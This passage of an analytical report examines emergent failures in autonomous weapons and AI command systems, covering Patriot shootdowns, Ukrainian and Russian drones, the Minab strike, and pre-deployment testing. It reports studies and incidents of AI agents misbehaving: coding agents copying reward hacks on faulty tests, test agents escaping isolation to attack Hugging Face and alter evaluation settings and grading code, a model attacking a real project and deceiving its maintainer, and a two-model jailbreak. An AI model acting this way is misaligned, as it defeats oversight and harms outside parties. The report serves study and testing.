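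The first is emergence within the assembly, meaning behaviour that nobody can trace to a particular component. Suppose several agents maintain a naval task group's shared map, each for a different area. Whenever an agent finds a gap, it asks the best-placed ship to switch on its radar. The flagship happens to be best placed for most gaps. Each request is reasonable, but there are so many that the flagship transmits all night and reveals its position to the enemy.

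Joint inconsistency occurs when outputs that are each valid on their own contradict one another, like the supply, strike and reconnaissance plans that were based on different timelines. On the supply road, one agent might extend the drones' patrol to 06:20 because the convoy is late, while another clears the artillery to fire through the same airspace from 06:00, as the original plan allows. Richard and colleagues point out that human staffs used to check for such contradictions when they talked to one another, and that this check is lost when software takes over the coordination.

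Errors can also spread between agents and seem more credible each time they are relayed. Suppose a patrol aircraft's agent reports a "possible submarine, low confidence", and a regional agent shortens this to "submarine" in its summary. The agent at headquarters receives both the report and the summary, and tells the admiral that two sources have found a submarine. It has counted one report twice, as the drones did with numbers. Whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself, according to the research that Richard and colleagues reviewed.

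The last pathway is configuration, the way designers connect the components. Suppose five air-defence launchers face five incoming drones. If a coordinating program assigns one drone to each launcher, the launchers engage all five. If the same launchers, with the same missiles, each pick the most threatening drone on a shared map, they may all fire at one drone and let the other four through.

Some civilian evidence suggests that configuration matters. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of framework, the software that connects the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. They also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which alone complied with less than 3% of the attacker's requests. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than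 an accident in a command system, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their conclusions in command and control.

Using the same model throughout a force creates a further risk, because its copies can all fail at once for the same reason. If six drones use the same classifier and it mistakes a common type of farm trailer for a rocket launcher, checking one drone's result against another's is unlikely to catch the mistake.

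### How cheating spread among coding agents

Language-model agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round worked. Reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

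Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input.

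In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Honest solutions therefore appeared as rejected, and successful cheats as accepted.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
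| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged and nearly always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the last row, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. Vaid gives two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why the same cheat spread much more when it carried that label. The record also shows agents a working method, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

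Agents could start cheating without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence in their instructions, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study larger groups. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Cheating occurred in 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, compared with 2% of the rest.

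Warnings helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one the system had accepted. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings from the honest agents and 30% without them.

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, and two open models, cheated more when they saw an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

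### From coding agents to weapons

The six drones exchange positions and scores but have no software for imitating a teammate's solution, so they could not pick up such a habit. Agents that draft orders at headquarters could pick it up from a shared log of requests. Suppose an automatic check accepts any strike request that gives a distance of at least 300 metres from the clinic, and one agent gets a request accepted by measuring from the clinic's far wall. Other agents whose targets are too close could then find that request in the log and copy the method.

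Vaid's agents differ from such a system in several ways. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. No honest solution to the problems could pass, whereas on most nights an agent can guard a road without its task conflicting with the ROE. Cheating on a coding test also harms nobody, and a model may behave differently when a request concerns a lethal strike. A well-designed command system would also have a separate program to measure the distance and an officer to approve each request.

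Cheating also didn't always carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. A command agent that keeps the same context all night is probably most like the agents that stayed in a single conversation, so replacing it with a fresh copy between tasks might reduce the risk.

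### When the other system belongs to the enemy

Opposing forces' systems also interact, although nobody designed them to work together. Suppose country X sends four drones to a disputed valley. Country Y's software is set to keep 1.5 times as many drones there as X has, so it sends six. X's software has the same setting and increases its force to nine. The next totals, rounded up, are 14, 21 and 32. If each response takes 20 seconds, Y's software will have ordered 32 drones into the valley after 100 seconds.

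Neither side has fired, so both may have complied with their ROE. But if both commanders wanted a quiet valley, both systems have departed from their commanders' intent. Y's engineers might have tested their software against a fixed force of four drones, and in that test it would have stopped at six.

The numbers grow if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. Here it is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so each side's force more than doubles with every full round. If X's software kept only 0.6 times as many drones as Y, the product would be 0.9 and the numbers would shrink. Either side can stop the growth alone, but only by accepting that it will be outnumbered.

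In practice neither side could do this calculation, because armies keep their software secret from their enemies. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre writes that accidents are more likely between adversaries, partly because of incomplete information and a faster pace. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who worked at the Pentagon and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

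Scharre also warns of "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a system's predictable behaviour. If X learned of Y's rule, it could fly cheap decoys into the valley to draw Y's drones away from somewhere more important. Y could make its rule less predictable, but then its own commander would find it harder to predict the drones' behaviour.

### The Flash Crash

Scharre's main example of competing systems is the stock market's Flash Crash. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes.

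According to the market regulators' findings, the May 6 flash crash began when a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or the time. It completed the sale within 20 minutes, rather than the several hours it would normally have taken.

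High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, then began passing the contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's finding that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This increased the trading volume without adding many real buyers. Each program followed its own rule, and none of the rules called for a crash. The selling program's rule was to offer another 900 contracts in the following minute for every 10,000 that changed hands, so higher volume led it to offer more.

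Scharre combines this example with the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A system is tightly coupled if one failure quickly causes the next and leaves people little time to react. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, parts will eventually interact in a way that nobody foresaw, so accidents may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough period. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could form such a system and escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene. Scharre later raised the same fear in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calling the result a "flash war".

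The cause of the crash is disputed. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator said that the trader's conduct had been "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre therefore claims only that automated trading made the crash worse and that unforeseen interactions may have contributed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* goes further, calling high-frequency trading algorithms the "primary drivers", though it concedes that the definitive cause has not been established. Scharre's more cautious claim is enough for the analogy, which depends only on automated systems having made a bad situation worse before people could react.

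### Why armies have no circuit breaker

After the crash, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" for individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule, which requires US exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes. Single stocks continued to crash suddenly, but the breakers limited how far prices could fall. On one day in August 2015, they halted trading more than 1,000 times.

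Circuit breakers work in financial markets because exchanges and regulators have authority over every trader, but no one has such authority over opposing armies. In Scharre's words, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A hotline between capitals lets leaders talk but does not stop the machines on either side.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes creating a substitute by treaty. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the measure rose too fast, software in every autonomous weapon and decision-support system would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

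The Center acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the breaker. It suggests using measures that capture subtler forms of aggression and allowing proportionate defence, and it argues that a local defeat may be better than a wider war. Other objections seem harder to answer. Neither side could easily check that the other's weapons contained the breaker, and a side that paused alone would be exposed. An attacker might also take a bridge and then deliberately trigger the breaker to freeze the defender's response. A stock exchange can track prices at every moment, but armies often take hours to establish how many people are fighting and where.

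Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A program can trade the same contract hundreds of times in a minute, but a drone has to fly to its target and can fire each missile only once. If the six drones carry four missiles each, the swarm can fire at most 24 missiles before someone has to reload it. These physical limits give people time that stock traders did not have. They matter much less in cyber operations and jamming, where systems can act on each other within milliseconds, or in missile defence, where people already have little time.

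Errors have worse consequences in war, however. An exchange can cancel trades after a crash, but nobody can reverse a strike, and the other side may retaliate even if it suspects a mistake. Human involvement would not necessarily help. The Center argues that people made the Flash Crash worse by selling as prices fell, and that commanders with only minutes to decide might defer to the software.

The Center also explains that if a system aims only to maximise its chance of winning, escalation may be its best move whatever the enemy does, even though both sides would be better off if neither escalated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Similarly, none of the models in Payne's simulated crises ever chose to make a concession. Outside simulations, the case for a flash war still rests mainly on the analogy with markets, and the Center gives no example of two armies'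 systems escalating in this way.

### Why smaller wars may matter

Discussions of accidental escalation usually concern great powers such as the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

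They suggest that when many different kinds of AI systems and people interact in such wars, failures become harder to predict, observe, attribute to someone and stop. The number of possible interactions rises quickly as parties are added. If two armies have one system each, there is only one pair of systems that could interact. In a civil war with two armies, three militias and two foreign sponsors, each with its own system, there are 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 pairs. Few of those parties would have tested their systems against the others.

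A local accident could also draw in larger powers. According to Kempkey and colleagues, the great powers avoided direct war during the Cold War partly because they had several hours to make decisions and channels for communicating with each other. Sponsors also had some ability to restrain their proxies or deny responsibility for them. Autonomous systems and shorter decision times could weaken these safeguards. If a militia's drones shot down an aircraft belonging to its sponsor's rival, the sponsor might have only minutes to show that it had not ordered the attack.

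The argument about mixed agents is presented as the most speculative part of the analysis, with no estimate of its probability. It also depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI. So far, the evidence for such a spread mostly concerns simpler technology. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but Kempkey and colleagues note that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has passed between conflict zones and such groups. Better AI could also help outsiders monitor these wars, which would make some failures easier to detect.

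## Incidents in operations and tests

The mechanisms described so far come mostly from experiments and worked examples. Deadly departures from orders have occurred in real military operations, but investigators do not appear to have shown publicly that any of them was emergent. The closest military case is an American missile battery that shot down an American jet in 2003. The clearest recorded case of emergent departure occurred during OpenAI's tests of software agents in July 2026. Colonel Hamilton's rogue drone existed only in a thought experiment.

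### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, and can launch interceptors automatically or on a crew's command. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's rules of engagement let the crew fire on such a missile in self-defence. The crew checked for the coded radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired.

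The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board also thought the ROE did too little to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft the software had misclassified.

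The crew therefore seems to have followed its ROE while doing something no commander wanted. The case of the pickup that three relayed reports pushed above 90% is similar, because weak evidence again satisfied a rule meant to require strong evidence. But the Tornado's loss looks more like a design oversight than emergence, since anyone could predict without a simulation that broader criteria will match more friendly aircraft.

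The second shootdown, on 2 April, is harder to classify. According to Scharre, a battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with each other. Headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers released the interceptors, which shot down an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy.

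A combination of events, each tolerable by itself, killed White. One radar alone would not have produced the interference, and a battery in manual mode does not fire when ordered to get ready. The case is therefore a fair candidate for an emergent departure.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had already shown that the software tended to misclassify tracks. Neither the later software nor the crews' training dealt with the problem properly. False tracks in general therefore belong in the foreseen row, and only the way this one led to a launch may have been new.

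In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out how many chances Patriot had to fire on friendly aircraft by mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, giving the units millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such opportunities and each carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful shot, the expected number of shootdowns would be two. A test programme with a few hundred flights would almost certainly have found none.

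### The drones near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, describes a test in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without any human input into the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, a claim that became public only on 10 June 2026.

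The drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to a second article in Small Wars Journal. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy's summary: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

If that is accurate, the drones behaved as designed, attacking what they found in the area where they had been set to attack everything. Nothing in the account suggests that the result surprised anyone. The case is important to the debate about autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence of departures from operational plans or rules of engagement.

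The case does show how a very broad order can hide departures from plans or rules of engagement. On the supply road, an observer could compare each shot with the 90% threshold and the distance from the clinic. Under an order to destroy everything, the observer could compare the shots only with the law of armed conflict, which still protected medics and any soldier who was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The published accounts do not state whether the drones could recognise such people.

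Ukraine's rules prohibit the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. If that prohibition already applied in 2024, the people who authorised the test, rather than the machines, broke the rules.

The evidence is also thin. Kokhanovskyy, the only source, wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal adds that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators may have nothing to check.

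These deaths may not have been the first of their kind. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that it was unclear from the panel's report whether the drones had killed anyone.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

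On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Investigators had wreckage to examine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the findings of a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts.

The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city had no encryption, so the experts could see the terrain images it used to navigate. They said its code also showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. They concluded that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it selects an object, such as a propane tank.

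The drone seems to have failed before it could attack any tank. The Insider reports that it did not manage to fly around a building near the petrol station and exploded close by. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that civilians were sheltering there. The autonomous drone killed three people, but probably not because its software had selected them as targets.

Whether this was a departure depends on Russian orders that nobody has published. If the operators meant to hit only the tank, the drone did not do what they intended. If they meant to set the petrol station on fire and did not care who was near it, the deaths were within their intent, although the attack may still have been unlawful. Either way, the most likely cause is poor obstacle avoidance, which is a malfunction or a known limitation of a cheap aircraft.

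Emergent behaviour among the drones is also unlikely. About six flew together, as on the supply road, but none was transmitting radio signals, so they could not have shared sightings or coordinated to close a gap.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for a treaty partly on the ground that such weapons show emergent behaviour, exploiting opportunities that their designers did not foresee. Neither the Bakhmut nor the Zaporizhzhia case supports that premise, because in both, people selected a type of target and the software searched for it. The legal argument may well hold without the premise.

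This account warrants caution because the officials belong to one side of the war. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article does not picture the one that killed the three civilians. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but it does not show what target the software had selected when the drone exploded. More evidence may follow, because Ukraine believes Russia has been testing such drones in the city since May, and Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea.

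### The school in Minab

The deadliest recent case involves software that does not itself fire weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Just Security explains that the school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which were a lawful target.

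Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike. Staff can first vet a target by checking the intelligence behind it, but this step is optional. It is not publicly known whether US Central Command, which ran the campaign, vetted the Minab target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said planners would have removed the site from the target list if they had identified it as a school.

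The data error is the best-documented part of the incident. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on it. The US had classified the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

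AI's role is less clear, and accounts of it have shifted. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Defense One (2026) describes Anthropic's language model Claude as one component of it. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI. They said AI helped mostly with unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was probably a fixed site on a list that Central Command had built over decades.

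By September, Pentagon investigators had reportedly named over-reliance on AI as a cause of the strike on an Iranian primary school, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television report on American coverage, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

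Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the Minab site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person still made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

These seemingly conflicting accounts can be reconciled, because a program that ranks database entries can recommend a school if people have wrongly listed it as a naval base. None of the accounts describes AI mistaking a picture of a school for a base. They also don't trace this target to Claude, although The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

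AI may still have made the mistake more likely to end in a strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems amplify existing failures. Suppose 1% of the entries in a database are out of date. A staff that strikes 20 targets a day will probably act on none of those entries on the first day, while one that strikes 1,000 will act on about ten. Comparing all 1,000 entries with recent images, at 20 minutes each, would keep 14 analysts busy around the clock. These invented figures suggest that checking is possible in a fast campaign but requires many more analysts.

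Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021. The comparison is a useful corrective because it shows how familiar this kind of error is, but it does not rule out that AI contributed in 2026.

The strike followed the operational plan, because the site was on the target list. It departed from the commander's intent unless the commander knew about the school, and nobody has produced evidence that the commander did. The missile apparently flew where people had sent it. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

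On present evidence, Minab was a foreseeable failure of people and databases, in which reliance on AI probably played some part. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the database in 2020. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). One could still argue that the failure was emergent. The analyst's tool stored the note, the database returned its entry and Maven ranked what it received. The fault appeared only in the assembled system, which lacked a check on the age of its information, the kind of missing requirement that Rushby describes.

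Maven's records could change that assessment. If a language model dropped the date of the imagery when condensing a report, for example, Minab would resemble the case in which a summary turned a "possible submarine" into a submarine. No public account describes an error like this.

### Trials of boats and target recognition

Accidents in trials are usually less deadly and better observed. In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents with the US Navy's uncrewed boats. In a test off California, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat rammed it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

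A person familiar with the accidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. No investigation has been published, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the accidents resulted from emergent behaviour or an ordinary malfunction, such as a lost message.

A simpler problem appeared in tests of an Air Force targeting system, which was right about 25% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. If the six drones on the supply road used such a classifier, about three in four of the vehicles that passed the threshold would be unarmed. Counting one sighting three times has roughly the same effect, but here a single badly calibrated component is enough to cause it. The same article gives Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of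 the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% overall for human analysts.

Such errors are serious, but after the test they are a known error rate and not an emergent departure.

### Agents that left their tests

The best evidence of emergent departures comes from outside the armed forces. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

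METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the evaluation was scored, and less for the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to reach the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

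This meets every part of the definition. The agents went beyond the limits of the test, and the attack grew out of exchanges among hundreds of them, so examining one agent alone could easily have missed it. Their focus on the scoring also fits the finding by Højmark and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make models seek reward from a grader.

People dispute whether the break-in was unforeseen. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. An ordinary failure of containment certainly contributed, since properly isolated agents could not have communicated. To find out how much the agents' interaction mattered, researchers could repeat the evaluation with working isolation and count how many agents still tried to leave the test.

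A second incident that month involved a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model attacked a real software project outside the test and deceived its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), states that no harm resulted. Anthropic described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

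The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A command system could likewise answer every question in a test such as ARMOR 2025 correctly and still approve a strike beside the clinic.

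Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Remarks that they were being tested also appeared more often in their output, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Neither incident is much evidence about the drones, whose software cannot plan an intrusion or write a message. They are more relevant to agentic command systems and above all to military cyber operations, where an agent might have orders to attack one network and leave all others alone. An armed force would probably also switch off some of a commercial model's usual safeguards, as the institute did.

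One difference is that both tests asked for hacking skills, so the agents were already attacking something, whereas an agent that schedules convoys is not. The institute's replay also gave the model a fact about its target rather than a clear order to spare it, and such an order might have worked better. Still, the two incidents show that capable agents can leave their permitted scope in practice, without an enemy and without anyone telling them to.

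### Gaps in the public record

The lack of a proven military case is weak evidence that such departures are rare. Armed forces keep their ROE secret, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a strike broke them. They also control the investigations. Central Command received the findings on Minab in April. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that senators were demanding their release. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to wait until after the midterm elections. By then the US had still not publicly accepted responsibility. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask about AI in targeting.

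Investigators may also have little evidence. A drone without a radio link transmits no data, and if its warhead explodes, the blast destroys its memory. The experts in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because some drones failed to explode and the computer was not encrypted.

Even a complete flight record may not show why a drone acted as it did, which is also why a misreading can be mistaken for initiative. If operators specify only propane tanks as targets and the drone attacks the smaller of two, it has followed its instructions. Its flight path will not show whether an unforeseen tendency led it to choose that tank.

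The publicly known cases are unrepresentative. The two Patriot shootdowns received unusually thorough inquiries, probably because allied airmen had died. A drone that strays from its route and returns without hurting anyone may never be reported. Much of the other public information comes from people with a stake in how the events are described, such as a manufacturer promoting its drones or officials describing their enemy's weapons.

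A rough calculation shows how many emergent departures could be missing from the public record. Suppose that one in 20 causes harm that outsiders notice, and that a government publishes the technical cause in one in five of those cases. The public would then learn of 1% of departures. If 300 had occurred, the probability that none had become public would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 100 had occurred, it would be about 37%, so a public record showing no departures would be compatible with dozens having occurred.

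## Testing for departures before deployment

Few departures reach the public record, so evidence about a new system has to come mainly from tests. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires tests to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers cannot write a test for a behaviour they have not anticipated, but they can list the outcomes that must never occur and look for them under as many conditions as possible. For example, a tester who has not foreseen that one early battery change could set off others can still program a simulator to raise an alarm whenever a stretch of the supply road has had no cover for ten minutes.

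This approach can detect only the departures on the list. For the six drones, the list might include a shot at a score below 0.90, a shot within 300 metres of the clinic, an uncovered stretch of road and a convoy that fails to arrive. It would miss drones that fly low over unidentified vehicles until all the drivers turn round, unless someone also thought to count the traffic. Departures from the ROE are generally the easiest to detect, because the ROE already contain numbers. Departures from the commander's intent are harder to detect, because someone first has to determine what the intent rules out.

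### What the American and British rules require

The directive's testing requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon. Testers must test it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. After the first operational tests, they must also check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and look for new "operating states". For example, if an update gives the drones a battery-saving mode, testers have to examine how the drones behave in that mode. They may have to test the whole system again if the update changes how the drones switch between modes.

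Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. The directive thus allows for problems that tests miss. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for testing standards that match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but it does not prescribe a method for finding emergent behaviour or set a maximum breach rate.

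These duties do not cover the agentic command system at headquarters, which is not a weapon. The Pentagon might buy it through a procurement route for software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined a hypothetical targeting programme on that route. It found that the programme could move from planning to execution without a fixed step for verifying that meaningful human oversight is technically possible.

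The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets the rules for all British defence projects that include AI, armed or not. It is organised around the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Testers must demonstrate the AI across that domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases, and show that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. If the drones' domain includes winds of up to 40 km/h, testers would fly them in winds of 40 km/h and then 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the drones may abandon the road but must not do anything dangerous.

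After an update, British testers must repeat old tests as well as run new ones, to rule out "unwanted emergent effects" such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The British rules are more specific than the American ones about where to look, but place less weight on an enemy who adapts. The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow that identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence.

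Live trials alone cannot meet either country's requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance updated in January 2026, explains that satellites now observe real-world tests and that British ranges cannot easily reproduce a battlefield with heavy jamming. Routine live tests of many connected systems would be too expensive. The ministry therefore wants to combine simulation, range trials and data from exercises and operations.

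### Simulating nights and searching for bad ones

Simulation is useful for finding emergent behaviour because testers can run all the parts together thousands of times. For the drones, engineers would first measure battery drain, radio range and classifier errors in real flights. They would then simulate perhaps ten thousand nights with random wind, traffic and faults, and check a sample of the results against further flights. This may reveal behaviour nobody expected and let them estimate how often it occurs.

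A simulator cannot reproduce behaviour that depends on conditions its builders left out. If every simulated drone has a perfect radio link, a lost connection will never split the swarm into two groups that each spread out along the whole road. JSP 936 therefore requires testers to analyse and mitigate the differences between the test environment and the final system.

Random simulation also finds rare coincidences slowly. Suppose the road loses its cover only if a gale blows, an operator recalls a drone and the enemy jams a link, all on the same night. If each occurs independently on one night in 50, they coincide on one night in 125,000. Ten thousand randomly simulated nights would have only about an 8% chance of including such a night.

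An automated search can find it much sooner. The search program simulates one night and measures how close the system came to a forbidden outcome, for instance by recording the longest gap in cover on any stretch of road. It then changes the conditions slightly and keeps the changes that lengthen the gap. A gale might produce a gap of three minutes, a recall during the gale six minutes, and jamming on top of both 25 minutes. The program might find this combination in a few hundred runs, because each change it keeps gives it a better starting point for the next.

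This works less well when a failure gives no warning, such as a gap that jumps from zero to 25 minutes only when all three conditions are present. The search can also keep finding versions of one failure and miss others. Its results do not give a failure rate. If 40 of 1,000 searched nights end in a breach, the real rate is not 4%, because the program deliberately chose bad nights. Testers need weather records and reports on enemy jamming to estimate how often such conditions will occur.

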